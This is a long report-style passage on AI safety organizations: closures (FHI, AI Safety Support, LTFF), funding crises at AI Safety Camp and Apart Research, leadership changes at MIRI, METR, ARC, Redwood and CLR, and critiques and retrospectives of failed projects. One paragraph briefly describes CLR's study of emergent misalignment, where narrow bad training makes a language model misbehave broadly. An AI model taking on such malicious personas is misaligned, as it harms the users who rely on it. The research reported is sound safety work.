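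FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy for its closure. Getting a small grant into FHI's account once took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it, and an administrator jokingly named this amount of work "the Oxford." Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that during the pandemic a donor offered to pay for a larger version of an FHI forecasting project. FHI did not go ahead, partly because the grant would have paid for outside software engineers and the university would have found it too difficult to accept.

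The university also had complaints. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the official email system and traveled without risk assessments, and the faculty once paid the monthly charges for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. These complaints were minor, but the two sides also valued different work. Philosophers in the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might change what people did. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research center in the same faculty, outlasted FHI.

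Sandberg, who had worked at FHI since 2006, accepted part of the blame, writing that FHI had not invested enough in university politics and had made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university.

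Senior staff discussed several ways to save the institute. Bostrom, FHI's director, could have handed its management to a chief executive, or FHI could have moved to an Oxford college or the physics faculty. It could also have left the university, but the staff valued their connection with Oxford. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him while it investigated. He could not contact his colleagues during the investigation, which cleared him that August.

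In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* concluded that the closure appeared to result from the faculty's decisions. Bostrom said that the university cited a lack of administrative capacity and denied that the email had played a part.

FHI was legally part of Oxford, so its researchers could not overrule the faculty or take the grant elsewhere. The Governance of AI Program, by then FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and did well as an independent organization. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. FHI still had most of its staff then, and a new organization could have hired them, although Open Philanthropy would probably have had to provide new money.

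### How AI Safety Camp and Apart Research survived

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program in which teams of newcomers work on research projects, often led by people who are not yet well known. In early 2024 its organizers were running the ninth edition, with 130 participants, without funding, and warned that they had no savings left to do so again.

One private donor had given €5,000. Five others had pledged a total of $7,000 through Manifund, a website that returns donors' money if a project doesn't reach its minimum. The camp's minimum was $28,000, so it needed another $21,000 to keep any of the pledges.

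One commenter thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason for not funding the camp. MATS, a more selective program, had become more prestigious and probably attracted stronger applicants. Only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later. An evaluation had estimated that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent, but the camp had commissioned the evaluation.

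The private donor, who worked at Apollo Research, replied that they might never have entered the field without the camp, and thought that four of the six people on their team had attended it. One of the organizers added that MATS could not take everyone worth training and that some participants went on to MATS later. Praise from successful alumni is weaker evidence than it seems, because people the camp did not help are less likely to be working in the field and answering such posts. The organizer was unsure how many of the successful alumni would have done as well without the camp.

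AI Safety Camp raised just enough for a cheap tenth edition. The organizers had no income from the ninth, and for the tenth they restricted stipends to participants from low-income countries. In a discussion of the camp's *We don't want to post again* (January 2025), an organizer calculated that stipends would make up 76 percent of a fully funded budget, and agreed that they provided not much more than 20 percent of the benefit. Applications for the tenth edition rose by 65 percent to 405, but the organizers were soon asking for money for the eleventh.

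Apart Research, which runs research hackathons and helps promising participants develop their work, had less room to cut spending. In 2025 it tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days, enough for about a year. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* reported that pay for eight staff made up nearly three-quarters of this budget, and that Apart might have to shut down or drastically shrink. Apart later said it should have followed its funders' shortfalls more closely. It had expanded assuming that its income would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024.

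Apart Research was still operating that November, when it counted more than 5,000 participants across 45 hackathons. Why it survived is less clear. Its fundraising appeal could have helped without reaching the full target, since $500,000 would have paid for about six months. Apart also lets other organizations commission hackathons and fellowships, and METR had used it to create hundreds of tasks for testing AI models. Such work could make Apart less dependent on general grants. Apart also reported that METR had hired a participant from one of their joint events, which gave donors a specific result to consider.

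Both organizations gained time, but their futures remained uncertain. The camp survived partly because its organizers worked without pay, an arrangement that had already ended badly for AI Safety Support's founder.

### What outlived the organizations that closed

Each closure left something that other people could use, though much of the work depended on particular staff and stopped when they left.

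| Organization | What continued or passed to others | What ended |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | The charity kept its sponsored projects; the online chat community stayed open | Its coaching, newsletter and regular help for newcomers |
| Arkose | An offer of advice to anyone planning similar outreach | Calls with senior researchers and support afterward |
| Center for AI Policy | Published reports, a model bill and a package of internal documents | Regular meetings with congressional staff; updates to the bill |
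| Future of Humanity Institute | A detailed final report; independent groups it had helped start; researchers who found other posts | The shared research group and its program for young researchers |

AI Safety Support's sponsored projects were safe because the founder paused a program, not the charity that held their money. The chat community needed little work, but the founder wanted someone else to take it over. The volunteer group AI Safety Quest was taking on several of the program's other duties.

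The Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77* listed what CAIP's staff finished in their last normal week, including an estimate of what the model bill would cost the government and companies. A successor can reuse that estimate and the internal documents, but it can't inherit a congressional aide's trust in a particular lobbyist. Green-Lowe had warned that closing would make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing.

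Arkose's most useful asset may have been its knowledge of which calls had worked and why. It had offered to show interested donors summaries of especially good and bad calls, but not to publish them. Anyone who repeats the experiment will have to ask Arkose's former staff what worked or find out for themselves.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) left the fullest record. It placed its final report (FHI, 2024) in Oxford's research archive on April 12, four days before it closed. The report covers its research, finances and mistakes, and gives advice to anyone who wants to start a similar organization. FHI's researchers had other places to work, but they no longer worked together. Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford to work on AI governance, and Anders Sandberg joined a new research center.

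### What an orderly closure requires

LTFF's closure in 2026 is the clearest example of an orderly shutdown, partly because its managers chose to stop while it still had about $3.7 million. This let them decide what should happen to the applications as well as the money.

Applicants had already told LTFF whether it could share their proposals with other funders. Where they had agreed, the managers moved almost all the applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors consider projects together. Those applicants did not have to reapply, and LTFF promised to answer everyone still waiting. AI Safety Support's founder had needed this kind of information three years earlier.

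When a group collects confidential records, it can ask the people involved whether a successor may use them. This step is easy to overlook, and once the group has closed, it may have no staff left to contact hundreds of people. Passing on the records without asking could breach those people's trust or the law.

LTFF also faced a conflict of interest. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, had started Lightcone Commons, a platform that normally takes fees totaling 5 percent. If all of the $2.8 million that the managers kept under their control had gone through the platform, the fees would have been $140,000. EA Funds reported that Lightcone agreed to waive them, but the waiver did not address the managers' personal ties to applicants.

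They also retired the fund's name, so its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will have to build its own reputation. This was fair to donors but made the new fund's start harder. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity, which advises donors on where to give, could not rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one. Longview Philanthropy was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, so donors lost two established options in the same year.

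LTFF had far more money than most organizations have when they close, but that is only part of the difference between its closure and others. FHI had a large unspent grant and several months' notice, but its leaders had no control over when it stopped, who received the money or what staff were told. One of its researchers learned from a university IT worker that it was closing and that he had to return his computer. CAIP had almost no money left, but its leaders still controlled its work and could choose what to finish and pass on.

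A small nonprofit can copy much of this at little cost. Its board can set aside the money needed to close and agree in advance on a date to close if no grant has arrived, counting only money that a funder has firmly promised. It can also raise emergency donations conditionally, as Arkose did when it asked for pledges and planned to collect them only if they added up to enough to keep it running. That way, small donors didn't risk paying for just a few more weeks before it closed anyway.

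The board also has to decide whether to close the organization or pause it. AI Safety Support's founder chose the word "pause" in case someone else wanted to reopen it. AI Safety Camp argued that restarting a program takes more work than keeping it going, because once the organizers have taken other jobs, someone has to rebuild it from scratch. A pause is therefore most useful when the board names someone to look after the accounts, records and remaining projects, and sets a date for deciding whether to reopen.

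## Changes of leadership and departures of founders, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and 2025, the top leader changed at MIRI, METR, ARC, Redwood Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. All five organizations kept operating afterward. Two of the outgoing leaders, Paul Christiano and Nate Thomas, had founded or co-founded the organization they left. Another founder, Beth Barnes, stepped down as head of METR and later returned to the role.

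| Organization and date | Outgoing leader | Successor | Outgoing leader's next role |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, June 2023 | Nate Soares | Malo Bourgon | President and board member |
| Redwood, around 2023 | Nate Thomas | Buck Shlegeris | Chief executive of Constellation |
| ARC, 2024 | Paul Christiano | Jacob Hilton (by January 2026) | US AI Safety Institute |
| METR, April 2024 | Beth Barnes | Emma Abele | Head of research |
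| CLR, January 2025 | Jesse Clifton | Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor | Part-time work at CLR and at a funder |
| METR, 2025 or 2026 | Emma Abele | Beth Barnes | On leave, but an adviser and board member |

### Researchers who hand over management

MIRI made Bourgon its chief executive in June 2023, after a trial period that began in February. He had joined in 2012, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon*, and became chief operating officer in 2016. MIRI described him then as second-in-command, in charge of finances, events and the operations team.

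Soares wrote that the handover mostly formalized an existing arrangement, since Bourgon had long run MIRI day to day. He added that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Growing public awareness of AI had opened political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them. The change of leader therefore accompanied MIRI's turn from research to policy and public communication.

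One reader asked why low morale was a reason to make the existing arrangement permanent. Bourgon replied that Soares had still been in charge and had shaped the organization's mood. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had lost hope in their research and showed their despair, and Bourgon thought this had been hard on the staff. He considered himself stronger at some parts of managing people and hoped to rally the staff.

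Soares kept some of his power after his change of title because he stayed on the board. Yudkowsky became its chair, which MIRI said reflected the influence his views already had. Bourgon, who succeeded Soares, did not join the board, so he answered to one that included Soares and Yudkowsky, a founder. The three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, and the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund the research he favored.

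A year later, MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team after Soares and Yudkowsky lost confidence in the team's work. Bourgon had taken over MIRI's management, but a research program's future could still depend on what Soares and Yudkowsky thought of it.

MIRI's new strategy also required less research judgment from its chief executive. When a reader asked why MIRI treated communications as separate from research, a staff member replied that reporters mostly asked basic questions, such as why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. Answering these questions did not take a research background, so an experienced manager could lead this work more easily than a search for new mathematics.

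MIRI had changed leaders before without changing direction. In 2015, Luke Muehlhauser left for a research job at GiveWell after three years in charge (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*). His replacement, Soares, was a researcher, and MIRI continued its mathematical program.

METR tried a similar division of labor in April 2024, four months after it became independent, when it made Abele executive director and Barnes head of research. The change was meant to suit the needs of a growing team and the strengths of its leaders, according to the opening lines of METR's announcement in PulseAugur's *METR names Emma Abele as new Executive Director*. Abele had been chief of staff and had taken on more and more of the management, while making the main decisions with Barnes. Her background was in fluid mechanics and education, not AI.

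The arrangement lasted about ten months. Abele went on leave in February 2025, and METR doesn't say why. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, Barnes is now chief executive again and oversees the technical team. METR's updates include an announcement of Abele's promotion, but not of her leave or Barnes's return.

METR has since divided its management duties differently. Its page *Chris Painter* describes METR's president as leading its dealings with governments and AI companies, and METR hired a chief operating officer in 2026. An organization of METR's size can spread a departing manager's duties among several people, while in a group of four they would probably fall to a researcher.

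There is little sign that Abele's leave disrupted METR. It posted eight updates in the twelve months through January 2025 and eight in the next twelve. This measure is crude because the updates range from job advertisements to reviews of companies' safety reports. But METR also raised far more money afterward and kept its access to AI companies' models.

In September 2026, Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* One researcher left METR for OpenAI after about 20 months, hoping to find out whether AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves. The researcher still thought that most research engineers who wanted to do good should choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic.

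### Founders who leave for another job

Christiano left ARC to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The US Department of Commerce said he would design and run tests for abilities that could threaten national security. He was better suited to the job than most theorists because he had overseen similar work at ARC until its evaluations team left to become METR.

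ARC lost its founder only a few months after its largest project, METR, spun off. It continued as a theory group under Hilton, though its closure would have surprised no one. Among these cases, ARC is the best evidence that a small research group can outlast its founder.

ARC's survival is still limited evidence. It shows that Hilton could keep a team together and pay it, but not whether the team chooses its problems as well as it would have under Christiano. A theory group may work for years before anyone can tell whether it chose its problems well. It is also unclear how much Christiano helped after he left, or whether any donors reduced their support.

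The government institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Christiano served as a senior technical adviser. In September 2026 he joined the boards of OpenAI and its affiliated nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He also joined the nonprofit board's safety and security committee.

At Redwood, a researcher took over from the person who did most of the management, the reverse of the handover at MIRI. Thomas was chief executive for two years, according to Redwood Research, and then ran Constellation, the shared office that had separated from Redwood. Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris* now lists Shlegeris as chief executive but gives no date or reason for the change. The dates suggest that Thomas left when Constellation became independent or soon before.

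Thomas and Shlegeris made most of Redwood's hiring decisions until about early 2023, when Ryan Greenblatt began to play a larger part. Greenblatt was more opposed to a large staff, and the other two were also coming to think they had hired too many people. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that Thomas did most of the non-research work as Redwood shrank. One more researcher then left for Anthropic, leaving only Shlegeris and Greenblatt.

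Redwood kept its agenda after Thomas left because Shlegeris and Greenblatt had developed it. Most of the staff left in the same period, largely because the research changed. Redwood still had money to rebuild, and Thomas remained chair of its board for a time, so his successor could ask him for advice.

PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, also changed leadership in 2024. In *New Executive Team & Board*, Ammann (2024) announced that she was stepping down as director to join ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Two colleagues took over and she joined the board. A board seat lets a former director pass on knowledge without doing the daily work, though the new leaders may find it awkward to reverse her decisions while she helps supervise them.

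### Losing confidence in the mission at CLR

Clifton gave the fullest explanation of any of these leaders. He had led CLR for about five years and believed that reducing s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, was the most important work in the world. In January 2025 he announced that he no longer thought anyone could tell whether such work did more good than harm (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

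Philosophers call this cluelessness, which differs from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a project either prevents one unit of suffering or causes one. If the chance that it helps is 60 percent, it prevents 0.2 units on average, so it is worth doing even though it may backfire. But suppose the evidence only shows that the chance is between 40 and 70 percent. The average effect could be anywhere from 0.2 units of added suffering to 0.4 units prevented, so nobody can say whether to expect help or harm.

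These numbers are invented, but an organization trying to influence conflicts between AI systems that don't exist yet does face this difficulty. The three other researchers on CLR's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton thought it made no sense for him to lead an organization whose priorities he doubted.

He went part-time at CLR, mainly to help with the handover, and took a part-time role at Polaris Ventures, a funder where he would lead grantmaking on animal welfare. He thought the grantmaking was more likely to be worthwhile, but was not confident that the same objection didn't apply to it. One commenter suggested treating an action's effects after roughly the first hundred years as negligible, which makes decisions easier but removes most of the reason for CLR to exist.

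Soares and Yudkowsky faced a similar choice when they lost hope in MIRI's research. They stayed and MIRI changed its work, while CLR kept its mission under a new leader. This may be because Clifton's board still believed in CLR's existing priorities, whereas MIRI's board gave great weight to Yudkowsky's views.

Cook, who led CLR's community team, and Taylor, who led its empirical research, succeeded Clifton. Both had joined CLR through its summer fellowship. They took the arguments about cluelessness seriously but thought the mission should continue. Taylor took her post only on an interim basis, giving herself four months to consider other options, and left in August 2025. Cook stayed, and Niels Warncke took over the empirical research.

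By the end of the year, the Center on Long-Term Risk had narrowed its research to two main subjects. The empirical team studied how language models acquire malicious personas. It had contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly at many others. It also worked on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behavior so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

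The conceptual researchers worked on safe Pareto improvements, which are ways of bargaining that leave every side at least as well off as before. For example, two AI systems about to go to war could agree to simulate the war and accept the result. The same side would win, but without the destruction. CLR began drafting proposals for AI companies. It also made Clifton's doubts about unintended harm part of its research plan by studying how promoting the idea might make such agreements less likely.

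Departures in 2024 and 2025 reduced CLR's capacity and forced it to cut back on building a community of people interested in its mission, though it still ran its fellowship and hired one of the fellows. It sought $400,000 for 2026 to expand again and keep 12 months of reserves. It is unknown whether any donors left because Clifton had publicly questioned the value of the work.

### Exhaustion without a successor

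None of the leaders in the table said they left because of burnout. Soares came closest when he described low morale and a lack of hope. He could move to another position because MIRI had a second-in-command with seven years in the job. When AI Safety Support's founder burned out, the program stopped because nobody was available to take over.

This difference also makes successions look safer than they are. Leaders who care about an organization tend to wait until someone can replace them. If they leave with no replacement, the organization often closes, and people remember a closure rather than a failed succession. The five organizations here all had someone willing to take the job, so their survival is weak evidence of what happens to organizations without a willing successor.

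### How much depends on one person's research judgment?

A small alignment group may rely on one or two people to decide which problems are worth years of work. The researcher who left Redwood for Anthropic gave some support for this view a year after moving. He blamed much of his low output on not finding projects with good enough core ideas, and he thought working with Shlegeris and Greenblatt was an excellent way to find them. He planned to stay at Anthropic but collaborate with them more closely.

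Shlegeris also thinks one or two hires could have changed Redwood's history. Redwood talked seriously with Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic instead, and Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris believes either of them would have made Redwood's larger 2022 staff much more productive. Greenblatt was less sure, pointing out that Perez knew less about running experiments then than he does now.

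Greenblatt's objection suggests that people learn research judgment and that a founder can pass some of it on. Christiano did this for Redwood without working there. Shlegeris said that he and Greenblatt learned much of how they think about AI safety from reading Christiano's old blog posts and talking to him. Greenblatt thought the conversations mattered more than the posts. If he is right, a founder who leaves good documents but stops talking to the staff passes on only part of what they need.

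The cases support a limited version of the claim. MIRI, METR and Redwood changed managers but kept the people whose research judgment they relied on most, so they show only that managers are replaceable. ARC and CLR are better tests of whether a group can survive losing such a researcher. Both continued, but CLR narrowed its work, and its empirical research already had a separate leader and agenda before Clifton stepped down. A group is more likely to survive the loss of its main researcher if it has let someone else develop a research program.

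Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in the summer of 2026, but by November METR listed him among its technical staff. He may hold both positions. If he has left Redwood, only one of the two researchers who rebuilt it, Shlegeris, remains.

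## How failures are reported: retrospectives, outside critiques and silence

Most of what outsiders know about Redwood's mistakes comes from voluntary accounts by Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Ziegler. Alignment groups differ widely in how much they explain about their own mistakes.

A retrospective, or postmortem, is a published account of what a project aimed at, what happened and why. Someone thinking of trying the same thing would want it to contain five things:

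1. The goal, as the group stated it before the work began. A group that sets its goal afterward can always claim to have met it.
2. The result, in enough detail to show how far it fell short.
3. Rival explanations, with any evidence that favors one of them. If the idea was wrong, nobody should repeat the project. If the team carried it out badly, perhaps somebody should.
4. The cost in money and staff time. A negative result that took two people a month may be a bargain, but the same result after a year's work by a dozen people probably isn't.
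5. What the group would do differently.

Redwood's injury classifier shows why the original goal matters when judging a project. The project fell short, but a leading conference still accepted the paper by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, thought the reviewers had mostly liked the paper's use of a kind of failure that only people could define. He recalled that Redwood had chosen to include this somewhat arbitrarily and was more interested in whether a model could withstand every sort of attack.

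### Three accounts compared

The table applies the five tests to Redwood's September 2022 retrospective on the classifier, MIRI's December 2020 statement on its secret research program, and *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, a short notice from 2023. The last column includes founder JJ Hepburn's answers to readers' questions.

| Test | Redwood | MIRI | AI Safety Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal fixed beforehand | Yes, but no target failure rate | Broad aims, no measure of success | Not given |
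| Result | Missed, with examples and new measurements | "Largely failed," no technical detail | On pause, no account of what it had achieved |
| Rival explanations | Several, labeled speculation | Three, none preferred | Burnout and lack of money |
| Cost | Not given | Budget for the whole organization only | Not given |
| What to do differently | Three specific changes | Possible plans, none chosen | Better communication from funders |

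Redwood's account is the most useful because another team could act on its lessons, which are to reward attackers for finding flagrant failures, retrain more often, and choose a task in which only a capable model can do harm. The account does not include how much Redwood spent.

MIRI's statement would be much less useful to another research group, but it does contain one practical observation. When the pandemic closed its Berkeley office, many of its researchers moved into shared houses in rural areas. MIRI reported that the move helped them get feedback faster, aim their experiments better at the questions that mattered, and change course more often. The biggest of these changes, by MIRI's account, was dropping the 2017 program. The program was already in its fourth year and had disappointed its leaders the year before, so they might have dropped it even if they had stayed in Berkeley.

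The AI Safety Support notice is only a few sentences long, and Hepburn did not present it as a retrospective. Almost all the useful information came out because readers asked whether the cause was burnout or money and what other people could have done better.

It is unclear whether FTX's bankruptcy contributed to the closure. *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, a forum reference page, lists $425,000 in grants to the group by July 2022, including $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed four months later. Hepburn's answers don't mention FTX, but the group had lost the source of nearly half its listed funding. This makes it more likely that the bankruptcy contributed, though that depends on whether Hepburn had been counting on another grant. A retrospective with a table of income could have settled the question.

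### The 2023 critique of Redwood

At the end of March 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They had spent at least 50 hours on it and had shown Redwood a draft. It covered money and staff, which Redwood's own retrospective had left out. Steinhardt and Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, both replied to it.

The critics thought Redwood had produced too little for its money. Open Philanthropy had given it $10 million in 2021, when it had little track record beyond its founders' reputations, and another $10 million in 2022. The critics compared Redwood with CHAI, an alignment center at Berkeley with about $3 million a year, and put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times as much. Thomas pointed out that about a third of Redwood's money paid for Constellation. The ratio of 3.5 seems to include that third, and without it Redwood had about $7 million a year, or 2.3 times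 CHAI's budget. The critics accepted his correction to the total and acknowledged that Redwood compared better by number of staff, since only about half of CHAI's researchers worked on the most serious risks.

Thomas said Redwood had produced too little research, in substantial part because it had lacked the right structure and solid management. But he expected most of Redwood's value to come from a future in which it produced more research per dollar than it had so far. That is a reasonable description of what a donor pays for in an early grant, but it also means people have to wait longer before they can say the grant was a mistake.

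About ten people had left Redwood, some in several rounds of layoffs, and its research team had shrunk from a peak of 15 to 10. The critics had heard of people losing their jobs after a personal setback made them temporarily less productive, and of trial periods lasting up to four months. They said Redwood was already changing how it managed and dismissed people. Outsiders could not check most of these stories because the critics were protecting their sources, but a former employee replied that their own experience had been awful for much the same reasons. Another person had learned from an automated email that their short contract was over, and after talking to Shlegeris attributed this to a communication problem.

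Someone from ARC Evals, the team that became METR, said three of its employees and two people working there on a trial basis had come through Redwood's training programs and other efforts to bring people into the field. A count of papers would miss this benefit.

The critics noted that Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, about the experience they would expect of a new PhD graduate. They described Shlegeris as having three years of software engineering experience and a limited research background. Steinhardt replied that Shlegeris was a stronger researcher than most people with PhDs in machine learning. He thought Shlegeris was weaker than they were at running experiments but very strong on concepts. Some of the critics changed their minds about Shlegeris as a result, but the critics did not withdraw their broader point that Redwood needed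 senior people who had done this kind of research before.

The critics also objected to Redwood's ties to its main funder. They wrote that two Redwood leaders had current or past relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, that a Redwood board member was married to another grantmaker there, and that one of Open Philanthropy's heads sat on Redwood's board. A commenter was surprised that Thomas, who had seen the draft, had not answered this section or the one on senior staff. Someone else argued that a funder should want a board seat, and that investors in FTX had been wrong not to take one. This is a good defense of the board seat, but it doesn't address the personal relationships.

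Steinhardt broadly agreed with the critics that Open Philanthropy had neglected other good researchers. He thought it had failed to fund some academics who were obvious choices, and he suspected it was biased against academia. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that they had been busy with applications from people who had lost FTX money and had been slow to contact the academics he suggested.

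The criticism of Redwood's changing agenda has held up best. The critics counted two disruptive pivots, each of which led to job losses, and thought Redwood might have avoided them by seeking wider advice at the start. Redwood had also brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a short interpretability program, though the critics said it did not intend to pursue that research for more than another six months. They credited Redwood with dropping disappointing work, which they thought many academic labs failed to do. Shlegeris and Greenblatt later agreed that Redwood had hired too quickly.

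### Does every ambitious failure look obvious afterward?

The critics called the injury classifier's failure "wholly unsurprising." Hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against deliberate attacks, with little success. On one standard benchmark, the best image classifiers were right less than half the time, even when attackers could only make changes that a person can barely see. Redwood had attempted a harder task, in which attackers could write anything they liked.

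Steinhardt answered that someone could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that failed. People had advised him against many of his own most successful projects, and if those had failed, his advisers would have seemed wise. He said a random machine learning researcher would have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but that he himself would not have treated that as a reason to avoid it. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem and pursued it badly.

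A calculation with invented numbers supports part of his argument. Suppose a good lab chooses projects with a 20 percent chance of success and a poor lab chooses projects with a 5 percent chance. A donor who can't tell which is which starts at even odds. After one failure, the probability that the lab is poor is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent, so the donor has learned almost nothing. After ten failures in a row, it is 85 percent. Few alignment nonprofits attempt ten large projects, so a donor has to look at why a project failed as well as whether it did.

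Steinhardt partly supported the critics on that question. He had advised Redwood on its next adversarial training experiments, which used simpler tasks. The team made less progress than it wanted and stopped after several months. He thought it should have been able to make that decision within one or two months. Part of the delay came from not knowing earlier research, since the team once spent a few weeks stuck on what was essentially a standard problem. Redwood's retrospective had presented these simpler tasks as its next step, and Steinhardt reported how they turned out in a comment on someone else's critique.

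The critics replied that they had meant a more thorough look at the literature might have given Redwood a new idea for tackling the problem. They said they had never objected to the choice of problem, and conceded that too much reading could also make researchers dismiss ideas too easily.

Hindsight also affected another of their arguments. They thought Redwood's best paper was no more impressive than two papers by people who had cost far less, one written mainly by two independent researchers and the other by two PhD students. They admitted picking these examples from the best of other people's work. A donor in 2021 could not have known which independent researchers would write excellent papers, so the fair comparison is with everyone who looked equally promising at the time, including those who produced nothing.

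Before it starts work, a group can write down how likely it thinks success is and what result would make it stop. Readers can later judge its decisions against what it believed at the time.

### Why retrospectives stay unwritten

People who have just closed an organization are often too tired to explain it. Hepburn published the short notice because "if I wait till I write a longer explanation, it will not happen." Redwood's critics estimated that writing up research takes 10 to 20 percent of the time spent on a project, or five to ten weeks of one person's year. A group that has run out of money has to do that work unpaid, just when its staff most need to look for other jobs.

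They may also worry about their next application. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* cites the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organizations' failures were truly someone's fault, and what share were treated that way. The executives usually answered 2 to 5 percent to the first question and 70 to 90 percent to the second. Edmondson concluded that many failures go unreported for this reason.

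The critics argued that Redwood had little financial incentive to write for outsiders because Open Philanthropy's staff worked in the same office and already knew its plans. Groups with distant donors may fear that honesty will cost them a grant, but a group this close to its donor can be entirely honest in private and still publish little.

Reasons that reflect well on everyone are easier to publish. *Closing the LTFF* explains that few funders supported AI safety when the fund began in 2017 and that others have since appeared. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the head of a small group that makes forecasting and estimation software announced a move to Google DeepMind. According to the notice, three of the group's tools would keep running and two others, which had not worked for some time, would formally end. The Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented young people, gave three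 reasons for closing, including, with unusual directness, that its programs had achieved less than it expected.

Some failures are never explained publicly because the research is confidential. MIRI kept most of its other research secret too, and warned that the papers it did publish were unrepresentative, so outsiders could not infer much about the failed program from them. Redwood also left many projects unpublished, though the critics did not think secrecy was the reason, having heard that some of Redwood's leaders worried about adding weak papers to the field. The critics argued that other labs could still use rough results to decide what to work on, as long as Redwood stated its doubts. One commenter disagreed, saying that publishing more without doing more research would only lower the quality.

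A closing group may also not know why it failed, and a retrospective based on unexplained funding rejections would be mostly guesswork. Hepburn, who had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund repeatedly and sometimes succeeded, said its rejections were hard to interpret. An applicant who remembers a similar or weaker project getting money a year earlier may not realize that the fund's standard has since risen. Hepburn found it easier to accept losing to better projects in the same round. Arkose also had trouble interpreting rejections.

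### Do organizations learn more from failure than from success?

The research most often cited in favor of learning from failure is *Failing to Learn?* (2010), in which Madsen and Desai tried to separate what organizations that launch satellites and spacecraft learned from earlier successes and from earlier failures. They found that, in launches from 1957 to 2004, an organization's chance of success rose with the number of failures it had already had. Knowledge gained from success also faded faster than knowledge gained from failure, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

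*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual method for studying whether organizations learn from failure can find learning where there is none. The method estimates how an organization's chance of failure depends on how many times it has succeeded and failed so far. An example would be a company that never learns and whose fourth and tenth launches fail purely by chance.

| Launches | Previous failures | Previous successes before each launch | What happens |
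|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Three successes, then a failure |
| 5 to 10 | 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Five successes, then a failure |

Within each row, the number of previous failures stays the same. A failure starts a new row, so a failed launch always comes last in its row, when the company has the most successes behind it. In the calculation, past successes therefore appear to make failure more likely. But the company's overall risk isn't rising, so past failures must appear to make failure less likely to offset this, which looks exactly like learning from them.

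To see how serious this was, the paper simulated 1,000 random events, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The standard method found statistically significant learning far more often than the 5 percent of the time expected by chance. The paper then used a different method on real liver transplants, looking at how one operation's outcome affected the next few. It found little evidence of learning from failure, and by some measures one failure made another more likely.

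This makes Madsen and Desai's result weak evidence on its own, but does not refute it. The paper lists their study among those using the standard method but does not reanalyze it, and additional controls can weaken or remove the false effect.

Even if the result is right, rocket companies have advantages that alignment groups lack. A rocket explosion is obvious, and the company usually launches another rocket, whereas an alignment nonprofit seldom gets such a clear result and rarely tries the same thing twice. Investigators of spaceflight failures can also be very thorough. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

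Hospital nursing may be a closer comparison, because its failures are mostly small and easy to work around. Tucker and Edmondson studied how nurses dealt with everyday breakdowns in hospital routines and concluded that the hospitals were not learning from these breakdowns. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai advised examining small failures and near misses before a large failure happens, and not stigmatizing the people involved. For Redwood, that could have meant examining, while the project was still running, why its contractors kept reusing the same trick.

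### Praise for candor and changes of plan

Readers often thank a group for admitting failure. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update admired its "impressive epistemic humility." Another called Thomas's answer to his critics impressively humble and open, but said they knew very little about the field and had no comment on the content. Such praise may encourage other groups to be honest, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the information.

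There is better evidence that groups learn from their own reports. A reader of Redwood's retrospective thought Redwood had changed its behavior considerably and had not overstated its results again. Steinhardt believed Redwood had also started paying more attention to other people's research.

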